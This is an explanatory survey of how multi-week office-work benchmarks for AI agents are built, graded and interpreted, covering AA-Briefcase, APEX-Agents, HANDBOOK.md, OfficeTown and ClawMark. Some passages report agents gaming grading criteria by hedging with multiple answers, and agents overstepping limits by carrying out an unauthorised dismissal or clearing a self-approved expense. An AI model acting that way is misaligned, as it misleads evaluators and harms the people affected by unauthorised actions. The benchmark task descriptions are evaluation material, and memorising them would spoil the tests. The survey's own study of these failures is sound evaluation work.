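# Multi-week knowledge-work benchmarks: how they are built and what they measure about AI agents

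## What these benchmarks are and why they were built

AA-Briefcase is a benchmark that compares AI models on a fixed set of office-work tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, released it in June 2026. Its 91 tasks are divided among four simulated projects, each spread over several weeks. For each task, a model receives a written request and a large folder of emails, chat logs, meeting transcripts and spreadsheets. It has to produce a finished piece of work, such as a financial model or a board presentation. The model has no internet connection, and nobody answers questions while it works.

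Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase because people had begun to give models longer and more complex professional work, and the company wanted a test that resembled it. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) contrasts the benchmark's projects with "single, disconnected prompts". Specialists in data science, product management and corporate strategy, from firms including Google and McKinsey, spent months developing the tasks.

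### From model to agent

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To open a spreadsheet or save a memo, it needs a harness, which is software that passes it the task, carries out the actions it proposes, feeds back the results and enforces limits. An agent is a model working in this loop, choosing actions until it submits or stops. Researchers disagree about whether the harness is part of the agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats them as separate, while *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts the harness as part of the agent. The distinction matters because Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, so a benchmark score always reflects both the model and the harness.

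AA-Briefcase uses a harness called Stirrup, which Artificial Analysis describes in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The agent has one main tool, which runs commands and code, and a second for viewing images if the model can read them. It works in a sandbox, an isolated computer that holds the source files and the usual software for documents and data. It can take up to 500 turns, each of which is one response from the model, usually with an action. The agent ends the run by either submitting a list of files or declaring the task impossible.

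A deliverable is a file that the agent hands in. Part of the grading uses a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria for that one task. For example, a criterion might require a memo to use the revised budget rather than the draft it replaced. Experts cannot read every submission from every model, so another AI model, called the judge model, reads the deliverable and decides whether it meets each criterion.

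### What "long" means

The weeks in a multi-week benchmark are part of a fictional timeline, so agents don't wait for real weeks to pass. Each AA-Briefcase project is divided into consecutive weeks, with two to five tasks in each.

The agents themselves spend only minutes on each task. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 24 minutes per task, and MiniMax-M3, which ranked well below it, averaged about 25. Most of this time goes into producing text. Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated 28.5 minutes per task for Claude Fable 5, the leader at launch, based on 139,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models write) at 91 per second, plus about three minutes for running tools. Hardware twice as fast would halve the writing time without making the task any easier.

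Turn and token counts don't depend on hardware speed, but they measure effort, which agents can waste. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash used more tokens than any other model at launch, about 146,000 per task over about 88 turns, but finished far below the leaders.

Human completion time, the time a skilled person needs for the same task, is more informative about the task itself, but it is hard to estimate. For OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of single office tasks, GDPval, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report an average of 7 hours of expert work in *GDPval*. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, reports a median of 2.34 hours for the same benchmark. Part of the gap arises because a few tasks that take weeks raise the average but have little effect on the median. It is unclear how much of the rest depends on who made the estimates. The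 launch article for AA-Briefcase gives no human completion time, so "multi-week" can't be taken to mean weeks of human labour per task.

None of these measures captures what makes a long task difficult in its own right. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, defines "time horizon" as the human completion time at which a model is predicted to succeed at a given rate. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. It treats the search for a few facts in ten million words the same way, since many people could divide the text among themselves. Reading through hundreds of files in an office benchmark is partly that kind of search. Length adds difficulty when the agent has to reconcile what it found and build on it.

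In a long-horizon task, later steps depend on earlier ones. Wang and colleagues define such a task as one whose outcome depends on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from trouble over repeated interactions. "State" here means whatever the agent has already learned, decided or changed. For example, an agent that uses a headcount figure in a forecast must use the same figure in the memo that explains the forecast. If it later finds that the figure is outdated, it must correct both documents.

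Chen and colleagues use a simpler definition, the number of sequential decisions a task requires. The dependency definition suits office work better because one command can read a hundred files, so the number of steps depends heavily on how the agent chooses to work. Wang and colleagues add that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations, so a long log may indicate errors.

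The term "long-horizon" is often also used for long context, which is how much text a model can attend to at once, and for long-term memory, which is the ability to keep information from one session to the next. Chen and colleagues point out that a task can be long-horizon without needing either. AA-Briefcase supplies a great deal of text, but each task is a separate run, so an agent never has to remember its own work from an earlier week.

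### The product rule

When the steps of a task depend on earlier ones, small error rates compound. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is then p^n. At a 99% success rate per step, a 100-step task would be completed about 37% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the rule around and ask how many steps a model can manage before its chance of success falls to a chosen level s. The answer is

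n = ln(s) / ln(p).

Perhaps the best theoretical argument for building long benchmarks is that small differences in accuracy per step lead to large differences in how long a task a model can complete. With a 50% chance of success, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete a task of about 69 steps, while a model with 99.9% accuracy can complete one of about 693. The two models would score nearly the same on a test made of single steps.

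Real models break the assumptions in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several common words. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it needed no plan or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run fell below half within 15 turns. With a steady 99% accuracy per step, that chance would still have been 86%. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, models made more new mistakes. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, so it may not apply to current agents.

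More recently, *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite deviation. It tested 19 models on jobs carried out through web services, first as separate subtasks and then in chains of up to 20. Excluding chains that no model passed, the models completed 74% of the 20-subtask chains, whereas multiplying the pass rates of the separate subtasks predicts only 41%. The chains required fewer steps than their nominal length suggests, since the median successful run needed only 14 calls. Failures were also concentrated at the end. In 77% of failed runs, the agent did the work correctly and went wrong only in delivering the final answer. The product rule is therefore best used as a baseline, and a result above or below it is a reason to examine how errors arise and whether agents repair them.

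### From coding tests to simulated projects

The benchmarks that led to AA-Briefcase began with programming, where a machine can check the answer. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems drawn from a 2023 benchmark, an agent receives the code of a real software project and a report of a problem in it. *Benchmarking methodology*, from Mercor, a company that builds tests with professionals, explains that tests that failed before the repair must now pass and tests that passed before must still pass, so no judge is needed. Programming benchmarks like this one brought real working material into agent evaluation, but only for work that a program can check. They also no longer separate the best models. Mercor's page of current results, *APEX Benchmarks*, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 98.2%.

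GDPval extended benchmarking from code to office deliverables. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations, and each pairs a request with work a professional produced, so graders can compare a model's version with an expert's. It mostly leaves out the work of finding the information a task requires. Patwardhan and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the prompt supplies the full context, whereas in a job "it often takes effort to figure out the full context of a task". They also found that models did worse when the prompt contained less context. According to *Joules-to-GDP*, the median GDPval task comes with one reference file.

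APEX-Agents, which Mercor released in January 2026, made finding the relevant information part of the task again. *Introducing APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and Nitski, 2026) describes workplace context as "messy, incomplete, and spread across documents and chat threads". To reproduce that context, Mercor had teams of professionals act out a project over 5 to 10 days, in roles such as partner and analyst, with one person playing the customer (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*). The emails, notes, spreadsheets and slides from each project became a "world", with 166 files on average. Mercor built 33 worlds in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and experts wrote 480 tasks that an agent could solve only by using the files and applications in them.

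The tasks are much shorter than the projects around them. In one, the agent has to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio from a share price in a valuation model and earnings in a set of annual accounts. The answer is a message in 422 of the 480 tasks, and the other 58 require a file. The experts estimated 1.82 hours per task. When other experts did 96 of the tasks, they took 1.37 hours per task. The estimate for those 96 was 1.70 hours, about a quarter too high.

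Each task had about four criteria, and an agent had to meet all of them within 250 steps. At launch the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, did so in 24.0% of attempts. Its one-point lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was not significant. Inconsistency was a large part of the problem, since GPT-5.2 solved 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight tries, but no model solved more than 13.4% in all eight.

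Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that by the summer, models had raised their scores by giving several answers to questions with one right answer. The fault was in the grading criteria, which covered only whether the correct answer was present, not whether other answers came with it. The judge model had agreed with human graders on 98.5% of verdicts in January. Version 1.1, released in September, gives no credit for such hedging. Mercor also audited the tasks and placed the facts that settle ambiguous points in emails, spreadsheets and other documents, where an agent has to look for them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of runs, against 93.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The new version is smaller, with 240 tasks in 31 worlds, according to Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* dataset page.

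Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 led in September with 68.6%. By late November, Mercor listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2%, Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1%, each with a margin of error of more than four points, so their order is uncertain. These scores can be fairly compared with September's but not with the 24.0% from January, because the tasks were made clearer in between and that alone raised scores.

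AA-Briefcase, the latest of these benchmarks, has tasks that build on one another from week to week, whereas each APEX-Agents task draws on a project that is already complete. Its pool of source files is also larger and messier. Agents usually have to produce finished files. The grading covers correctness and also compares how well two models analysed and presented the same material.

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do digital work, describes two scales for comparing these changes. Openness is how much the agent has to discover for itself before and during the work. Persistence is whether its responsibility ends at delivery or continues through feedback and later events. Openness increased a great deal from GDPval to AA-Briefcase, but persistence hardly changed. An AA-Briefcase run ends when the agent submits its files, so the agent never has to respond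 to a manager's questions about the board presentation.

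## How a project is assembled from scattered source files

The project's source files contain almost everything an AA-Briefcase agent has to discover. The designers have to scatter the facts widely enough that the agent must search and compare, but still leave one answer that a competent professional would accept.

### Folders, emails and chat logs in AA-Briefcase

The four projects, or scenarios, are in data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. There are 91 tasks and no more than five a week, so together the scenarios must cover at least 19 weeks, an average of nearly five weeks each.

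Artificial Analysis counts nearly 2,000 source files in total. Some are exports from email and Slack, a workplace chat service, and these contain more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. An agent that opens the right Slack export may still have to find a few relevant lines among thousands.

The launch article also refers to "thousands" of input files, and one sentence reads as though each project had that many. That can't be right if the total is just under 2,000, or about 500 per project. The word may be loose rounding, or it may come from counting a shared file once for each task that can use it. Artificial Analysis puts the number of input files for a single task in the hundreds.

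The agent finds these files in two read-only folders, according to the Artificial Analysis methodology. One contains reference material for the whole project, and the other contains documents for the current week. Each week has its own sandbox, so a document that belongs only to week five isn't available when the agent works on week two. Tasks in later weeks may also come with base-case files, which are standard versions of earlier work that every model receives.

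Besides the source files, the agent gets overviews of the project and the week, the request, and the exact names of the files it must hand in. It doesn't have to guess who the client is or whether to produce a memo or a spreadsheet. But some requirements appear only in the source files, and the rubric covers those as well.

The source files are a mixture of real, augmented and synthetic material, including interview transcripts, market research, standards documents, app-store pages and papers for board meetings. "Augmented" presumably means that the designers altered or extended a real document. Real documents contain detail that is hard to invent, but they rarely contradict each other exactly where a test needs them to, so designers have to write or change some files. Another problem with real documents is that a model may have learned the facts in a published report during training and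 can use them without opening the file, which it can't do with the accounts of an invented company.

The specialists who wrote the tasks, some of them from Boston Consulting Group, drew the problems from their own professional experience, so the problems probably resemble ones that come up at work. It is less certain that other specialists would agree with every answer.

Artificial Analysis also identified the smallest set of files an agent must read to pass each rubric check. Some checks need only the written instructions, and others need five or more files. The company can then compare pass rates with how much searching each check requires.

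### A one-page overview of the egg market

Artificial Analysis keeps the instructions, files and rubrics of all four scenarios secret to reduce the risk that models learn the answers in training. A fifth scenario, AA-Briefcase Lite, is public and doesn't count towards any score. It simulates due diligence, the research a buyer does before an investment. The benchmark's results page, *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, shows submissions for one of the public scenario's deliverables, a market overview.

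The task is to write a one-page overview of New Zealand's egg market. One rubric check, W1-T1-A-03, concerns a percentage for Aurora Eggs. An early Slack draft gives 15%, and a later figure is 18%. The overview passes the check only with 18%, so both 15% and the average of the two, 16.5%, fail.

An agent that finds two versions of the same figure has to work out which is later and recognise the other as a draft. The later figure replaced the earlier one, so averaging them as if they were independent estimates would bring back half of an error that somebody had already corrected.

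A pass doesn't prove that the agent reasoned this way, because the check covers only the number in the deliverable. An agent that happened to open only the source with the later figure could pass without knowing there was an earlier one. A more thorough agent that also read the Slack draft would have to resolve the conflict between the two figures, and the draft could mislead it.

Check W1-T1-C-01, in the same task, involves a stale, or out-of-date, source. Stale sources can be harder to spot than drafts because people often label drafts, while an old report still looks finished. The agent has to compare the report's date with the task's date or find a newer source.

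### Rewritten company handbooks

Because outsiders can't see the scored scenarios, HANDBOOK.md is a better place to see how designers build such conflicts. All of its 65 tasks and their files were released by Surge AI, which produces training data and tests for AI models. In each task, an agent does routine office work while following a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The request is short, with a median of 53 words, and leaves out nearly everything that determines whether the work is right (Panavas, Minus et al., *HANDBOOK.md*, 2026). The agent has to find the missing information in the handbook and in a simulated office with files, email, chat and other services.

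Experts in finance, medical billing, insurance, logistics and human resources wrote ten base handbooks by adapting real policies from their industries. For every task, a builder then took one handbook and changed rules that would affect the outcome, such as who can authorise a dismissal, whether a laboratory result is valid for six or twelve months, and how large an expense can be before a manager has to approve it. The builder also created the inbox, chat history and spreadsheets, and wrote the criteria to fit the altered handbook.

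A model that has memorised the original handbook gets the wrong answer wherever the two versions differ. Surge AI contrasts this with τ-bench, an earlier benchmark of customer-service agents, which uses the same three-to-five-page rulebook for every task in a field, so a model can learn it once.

In one task, a colleague at the fictional Crestwood University asks the agent to schedule exit interviews for departing employees. The agent has a 41-page handbook, a staff list, seven emails, 17 tickets in an issue tracker and a calendar that already contains 283 events. To get the schedule right, it has to take account of the following:

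1. The tickets and the handbook's eligibility rules together determine who needs an interview.
2. The handbook's author has changed the scheduling procedure in an email, and the request tells the agent to follow the email wherever the two conflict.
3. The departing employees have replied with limits on when they can come.
4. The request rules out today and tomorrow.
5. The interviews have to fit into free slots in the calendar.

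The correct result is three interviews, on 12, 13 and 20 February. An agent that relies on any single source gets the schedule wrong. Three of the task's eight criteria require the interviews to be in the calendar at the right times. The other five require everything else to stay unchanged, so the calendar must end up with exactly 286 events and the mailbox with its original seven emails.

In this task, the handbook and the email contradict each other, but the request determines which one takes precedence, so the correct answer is clear. Programs can therefore check the result without a judge model, as they do for all 824 criteria in the benchmark. Of those criteria, 28% concern things the agent must not do.

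An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at its maximum reasoning setting passed 36.2% of attempts, the highest rate among 30 model configurations. The best model from any other developer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5%. Many failed attempts missed only one criterion. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one miss per attempt, the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort rose from 21.9% to about 46%. They argue against treating such attempts as mostly successful, because the missed criterion was often a safeguard such as a required approval.

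The difficulty in HANDBOOK.md comes more from applying rules than from searching. A run averages about 17 steps, and the median task folder has ten files, compared with hundreds in AA-Briefcase. Low scores on HANDBOOK.md are therefore good evidence that agents misapply rules they have read or could easily have read, but weak evidence about whether they could find a rule in a much larger collection.

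### Organisations run by language models

HANDBOOK.md sets the conflict first and then builds the files around it. OfficeTown, by researchers at Microsoft and several universities, instead simulates an organisation first and later picks tasks from the work it has done.

*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) starts with a description of an organisation, which can be as short as one sentence. The software expands this into departments, jobs, reporting lines and fictional customers. It then assembles a starting set of documents, some from the web, some adapted and some invented, much the same mixture as in AA-Briefcase.

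Language models play the employees. They send messages, hold meetings, assign work to assistant agents, review the results and ask for revisions. Each employee can open only the files that their role and the sharing rules allow. The files they produce stay in the organisation and become material for later work.

One simulated firm, Juniper Financial Modelling, started with 12 employees and 27 files. After 181 simulated days it had 497 files, counting repeated revisions of a file once. Wei and colleagues point out that this number measures how much material accumulated, not its quality.

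To make a task, the researchers choose an assignment and take a snapshot of the files available to the responsible employee at the time of the request, leaving out later solutions. Otherwise, an agent might find the finished work in the folder or rely on a decision that nobody had yet made. The researchers then edit the assignment so that it makes sense on its own, and every attempt starts from the same snapshot. AA-Briefcase's week folders serve a similar purpose to the snapshot, but they divide the material by week rather than by the moment of the request.

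The resulting benchmark has 406 tasks from 23 organisations. Each task has between 11 and 390 input files, with a median of 37. Adding up the files task by task gives 18,082, but only 6,951 of them are distinct. A total like AA-Briefcase's "thousands" can therefore depend heavily on whether repeated files are counted once or every time they appear.

In one task, a manager at a firm called Riverbend asks for spreadsheets that reconcile three groups of accounting discrepancies. One discrepancy is a $42.50 difference in card payments. According to a memo in the folder, the settlement records and fee details needed to investigate it are missing. The three differences must add up to $1,117.50, but a correct total isn't enough to pass. The agent also has to leave open any conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, such as what caused the $42.50 difference.

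A language model drafted the criteria for these tasks, and 71 experts reviewed both the tasks and the criteria. They examined 32,274 criteria for a larger pool of candidate tasks and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, roughly one for every eight criteria. The experts gave feedback on 394 of the 406 final tasks. However, the researchers later adapted the tasks and criteria without further human review, so the experts didn't necessarily approve the final wording.

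It is also unclear how closely the simulated paperwork resembles real office paperwork. At Juniper, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 played all the employees and their assistants, so the drafts and messages reflect how a language model portrays office life. In APEX-Agents, by contrast, professionals acted out the projects. Wei and colleagues say that validation against real professional practice still needs to be done.

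Although an OpenAI model wrote the office, the results don't show a consistent advantage for OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks in full, at 74.4%, but GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 33.5%, behind xAI's Grok-4.7 at 58.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 50.7%.

### The difficulties designers plant, and how they misfire

The methods differ, but the same few difficulties recur. *EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) adds them systematically. It represents each workplace task as a graph showing which steps depend on which, then uses the graph to find places to withhold a fact, contradict it or surround it with distractions. The graph is useful because a contradiction makes a task harder only if something later depends on the disputed fact. In the paper's tests, several models filled in missing details that only the user could know, without asking, and sometimes reached a result that appeared correct.

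Superseded figures, like the 15% for Aurora Eggs, are perhaps the easiest difficulty to plant, but an agent that always takes the newest number will pass many of these checks without using any judgment. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) makes this rule less useful. It simulates 30 projects in which colleagues share results, notice errors and correct them, and it keeps both the old and new values in a collection of 7,140 records. Some of its questions require the value at a particular time, so the older figure can be the right answer.

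The newest figure isn't always right at work. A later message may contain a typo, a proposal nobody accepted, or a summary by someone who missed the correction. A fair check therefore needs evidence beyond the date, such as a correction notice or a manager's approval, that the later figure replaced the earlier one. Without it, an expert could reasonably defend the older figure.

Stale documents raise a different problem, because the designer chooses how stale they are. In one HANDBOOK.md task, an agent at a pharmacy has to request an insurer's approval for a treatment. The handbook requires a laboratory result no more than six months old and tells staff to stop if it is older. The result in the folder is one day past the limit, so the correct answer is clear. But a one-day margin looks like a trap, and real files probably contain fewer of these than tests do. In the attempt that Panavas and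 colleagues describe, Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the laboratory result, a more basic error than the one the designers had prepared for.

Contradictions between two current sources are more likely to leave the truth unclear. An office worker would naturally ask someone, but an AA-Briefcase agent can't. Instead, it is instructed to record any assumptions in a summary submitted with its files. But for rubric checks, the judge model receives only the contents of the deliverable, so an agent with good reasons to doubt a figure has to explain them in the memo or presentation itself. Even then, the explanation may not satisfy a check that requires a single number.

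A source may also have an interest in the answer. In a HANDBOOK.md finance task, any unexplained item above $5,000 needs a manager's approval in a particular chat channel. The agent finds an approval for a $7,500 expense, but the analyst who spent the money posted it. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the poster's role, confused the analyst with the finance controller and cleared the expense. In a similar task that tests authority, a vice-president orders an immediate dismissal, although the handbook allows only two other people to authorise one. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every attempt that Panavas and colleagues examined, in one case after it had searched for the authorisation and found none.

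These cases have definite answers because a written rule decides them, but bias in an estimate is usually a matter of degree. In due diligence, for example, a seller's growth forecast is probably too optimistic, but it may not be false. Two experienced analysts could discount it by different amounts, so a pass-or-fail check that required one analyst's number would treat a professional judgement as a fact. It is safer to check something simpler, such as whether the deliverable names the seller as the source of the forecast.

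Putting house rules in a separate file tests whether the agent looks for constraints that the request doesn't mention. The test is flawed when the rules conflict in a way the designer hasn't noticed, or when following them to the letter would be foolish. HANDBOOK.md addresses the second problem by including some messages that legitimately override the handbook, as in the exit-interview task. Two of its tasks also include an outdated copy of the handbook, so the agent has to check that it is applying the current rules.

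Irrelevant material is easy to add but hard to make convincing. An agent can use a keyword search to rule out files that have nothing to do with the project. But if the designers create only what the tasks need, almost every file is relevant. *WorkWorlds* (2026), a benchmark that builds its company before its tasks, criticises two earlier simulations for using companies that consist of the systems and data the tasks need, with no history of past operations. This criticism applies less to APEX-Agents and OfficeTown, because much of their material comes from acting out a project or an organisation before anyone selects the tasks.

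### Errors in the answers

Sometimes the benchmark's own answer is wrong. WorkBench (2024) has 690 tasks in a simulated office with a calendar, an inbox and other databases. Two of its creators, Styles and Miller (2026), later corrected it, and they report in *WorkBench Revisited* that some requests used "more than" when the stored answer was for "less than". Another task gave no credit to a model that correctly refused to postpone a meeting by two hours, although the request ruled out meetings that ended after 18:00 and the delay would have made this one end at 18:30.

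WorkBench generated its tasks from templates and a small set of databases. Corrections to the benchmark changed the wording or the answer in at least 56 tasks, or 8% of the total, and raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57% with no change to the model. Mistakes like the ones corrected here are probably at least as easy to make when an answer depends on reading scattered emails and reports.

One remedy is to run several models on each task and inspect the failures. HANDBOOK.md did this repeatedly and revised any criterion that a correct reading of the handbook couldn't satisfy, or that let an obviously wrong solution through. This method is likely to be better at finding criteria that are too strict than ones that are too lenient, because people usually don't investigate a pass. The APEX-Agents criteria that gave credit for several answers at once were too lenient, and they stayed in use for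 months.

Publishing the tasks lets outsiders look for errors too, but the answers can then end up in models' training data. WorkBench has been public since 2024, and Styles and Miller report that the best score on it has reached 98%. They have no clean way to separate real improvement from memorisation. Artificial Analysis keeps the 91 scored tasks in AA-Briefcase private. Outsiders can study a public scenario to see how the checks work, but they can't examine the files behind a disputed answer in the scored tasks.

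## How weeks of work are simulated

Each AA-Briefcase run is separate, although Artificial Analysis's launch article describes tasks that "build week by week". A model could do week five before week one without changing what the scores mean. This limits what the results can show about sustained work.

### Separate runs and base-case files

The prompt describes the agent's task as "part of a longer workflow". But if the same model gets a task from the following week, it has no record of what it wrote, which assumptions it made or which sources it rejected.

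Some later tasks build on earlier work, which base-case files provide in a standard form. For example, a task in week two might require a revenue forecast, and a task in week three might require a board presentation that uses it. Every model would start the presentation from the same standard forecast, even if its own forecast was wrong by a third. Some later tasks may have no such file, so some probably depend on the model's earlier work much more than others.

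The stretches of continuous work are therefore short. Claude Opus 4.8 took about 24 minutes per task, and GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting took about 11 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). An average scenario has about 23 tasks, so Claude Opus 4.8 spent roughly nine hours on a whole simulated project, split into about 23 runs with no memory carried between them.

Within a run, the agent has to keep track of its own work. In the setup that Artificial Analysis describes, each command starts without the working directory or variables of the previous one, and the sandbox stops any command after 20 minutes, so the agent has to save intermediate results and remember where they are. A wrong figure entered early can spread to several deliverables before the agent submits them. AA-Briefcase tasks can therefore be long-horizon, but the dependencies between their steps last only minutes.

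Running each task separately makes the models' results comparable. When two models prepare the same presentation from the same forecast, the difference between their scores reflects the presentations and some chance. If each model used its own forecast, graders would have to decide whether to mark its presentation against the true figures or the figures in that forecast. A judge model comparing two presentations would also be comparing the effects of everything that happened in the preceding weeks.

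Separate runs also allow the benchmark to measure later work even when an agent makes an early error. At launch, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric pass rate but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to Artificial Analysis. If each project had stopped at the first imperfect deliverable, nearly all would have ended in the first week, leaving almost no data about later weeks.

### Twenty separate tasks and a chain of twenty

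The product rule shows how much the choice can matter. Take 20 tasks, and suppose a model has a 90% chance of completing each one when its inputs are correct. If the tasks are separate, the model completes 18 on average. If they form a chain in which every task needs a correct result from the one before, the first failure makes the rest impossible. The average number completed is then

0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²⁰ ≈ 7.9,

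and the chance of reaching the end is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

The model is equally capable in both cases, and its chance of getting all 20 separate tasks right is also 12%. But when it fails a task in the chain, it loses every task that follows as well, whereas failing a separate task doesn't affect the others.

| Success rate per task | Separate tasks completed | Chained tasks completed | Chance of completing all 20 |
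|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14.0 | 2.3 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 18.0 | 7.9 | 12% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 18.0 | 82% |

Chaining tasks barely affects the model with a 99% success rate, but the model with a 70% rate completes less than half as many tasks when they are chained. Scores from separate runs may therefore understate the gap between models on a continuous project.

Office projects lie between these extremes. A badly chosen chart colour in week two doesn't affect the work in week three, but a wrong headcount can end up in ten documents. People also catch many of their mistakes before they spread, which a strict chain doesn't allow for.

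The designers supply a base-case file so that a model's earlier errors don't harm its later work, but this also means the model has no chance to repair them. In a real project, someone preparing a presentation might notice that last week's forecast was wrong, correct it and warn the people who had already used it. AA-Briefcase scores don't measure whether a model can do this with its own work, or whether it can remember information across weeks.

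An agent given a base-case file also faces a slightly different problem, because it has to understand a spreadsheet it didn't build, much like someone taking over a colleague's project. This is common in office work and fair to test, but a model could do it well and still be bad at handling the consequences of its own earlier decisions.

### Projects that keep the agent's own work

*DeliverBench* (2026), another benchmark of professional work, distinguishes a project world from a staged project. A project world can contain many independent tasks, as in APEX-Agents. In a staged project, later tasks use the files produced in earlier ones, and requiring several output files isn't enough to make a task a staged project. AA-Briefcase has some features of both, because files carry over from week to week but the model being tested didn't make them.

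*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tests agents on 32 staged projects in which later subtasks depend on the agent's earlier decisions, calculated values and files. The projects come from people with varied backgrounds and concern everyday life rather than office work. They take place in a simulated world of 70 web applications and 194 services that keep their state, so what an agent changes early in a project is still there later. A single project can take thousands of steps.

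Programs check the final state of the services, and verifiers apply rubrics to the files the agent produced. Each project has 195 criteria on average. The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one, but no configuration completed an entire project.

The absence of any completed project is weak evidence that long projects pose a special difficulty of their own, because almost none would be expected at the subtask success rates that Chua reports. At a success rate of 38.5%, five independent subtasks would all succeed less than 1% of the time. An agent that met each of 195 independent criteria with 99% probability would complete a project only 14% of the time.

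Chua provides better evidence about the effect of length by evaluating some subtasks both alone and within complete projects, using the same scoring criteria. Performance was "substantially worse" within the projects, and stricter grading can't explain the drop.

However, moving a subtask into a project can change more than the length of the run. In a project, the subtask starts from the agent's earlier work, including any mistakes. To run the same subtask alone, an experimenter has to supply a starting state, and would naturally choose a correct one. In the full project, the agent also has to deal with a long record of earlier steps, and it may stop before reaching the subtask.

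If inherited mistakes cause most of the drop, correct base-case files in AA-Briefcase would prevent it. If long histories make agents less reliable, the drop would remain even when every earlier step was right. A test could separate these explanations by letting an agent work through the whole project, then replacing its earlier results with correct ones just before the chosen subtask.

Under either explanation, AA-Briefcase scores probably overstate how well the same models would do if they had to carry a project through from the first week. The size of the overstatement can't be inferred from everyday projects, because it depends on how tightly the tasks are linked and how easily an agent can notice and fix an error.

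### Simulated workdays and offices that change

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates single days instead of weeks. Each of the 56 workdays lasts nine simulated hours and takes place in its own company environment, with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent has routine duties and a project that spans several departments. Only the colleagues can complete the project's subtasks, so the agent has to coordinate with them while new events keep changing its priorities.

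Programs check the business outcomes, the timing and whether the agent did anything prohibited. A workday counts as solved only if the agent fulfils every responsibility and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). Of the 18 models, 13 solved fewer than 20%.

All-or-nothing scoring helps explain why the models' scores are so far apart. If a workday consisted of 20 independent duties, a model that solved 69.6% of days would need to get each duty right about 98% of the time, while one that solved 20% would need about 92%. The weaker models may therefore be doing most of the day's work correctly.

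Wong interprets the results as showing a substantial gap between current agents and the reliability that autonomous work requires. The results also show that the best current model can usually get through a day of linked duties without a disqualifying mistake. But each workday is set at a different company, so they don't show whether the model could continue the same work the next day.

The simulated colleagues are another limit because, as *CoworkerBench* (2026) notes, they follow behavioural scripts that the designers wrote. Scripts make it easier to give each model the same working conditions, but a scripted colleague can misunderstand a request or lose patience only in ways the designers planned. Simulated colleagues have become common in these tests. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), for example, gives programming agents 26 of them.

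*CoworkerBench* also uses a simulated clock. In one of its tasks, a financial analyst must give the chief financial officer a board presentation by 16:00. At 09:45 the analyst is pressed to answer a question, and an agent that replies "Most likely yes" fails one of the task's nine checks. The simulated clock makes this kind of test possible because the agent has to withhold an answer at one point in the day and still finish the presentation later.

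In *ClawMark* (2026), the agent continues the same work over several simulated days, and the office changes from one day to the next. Its 100 tasks last two to six working days each, with an average of 3.6. The benchmark calls each day a "turn", which is much longer than a turn in AA-Briefcase.

At the start of each day, the agent receives a message. By then, new emails may have arrived, and the calendar, files, spreadsheets or knowledge base may have changed. On average, the message announces 53% of the changes in a task. The rest are silent, and the agent finds them only if it looks again. The designers tied every silent change to at least one check, so an agent that ignores that change risks losing marks.

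One task lasts six days and concerns an insurance claim for ¥1.2 million of fire damage. On one day, a warehouse sensor log and an access record appear without notice, and a new rate table replaces the old one, so an agent that still uses the rates it read earlier will have outdated figures. On the second day, the agent must neither approve nor reject the claim, because the fire department's final report hasn't arrived.

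AA-Briefcase also contains superseded figures, but every version the agent is meant to compare is in its folders from the start of the run. In the insurance task, the agent has to realise that a figure it has already used may now be out of date, which probably requires a habit of rechecking.

*ClawMark* reports results for seven models from spring 2026, all of which newer models have since replaced. Programs applied 1,537 checks in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest weighted score, 75.8 out of 100, but no model got more than 20% of the tasks completely right. On the 73 three-day tasks, six of the seven models did worse on the second day than on the first.

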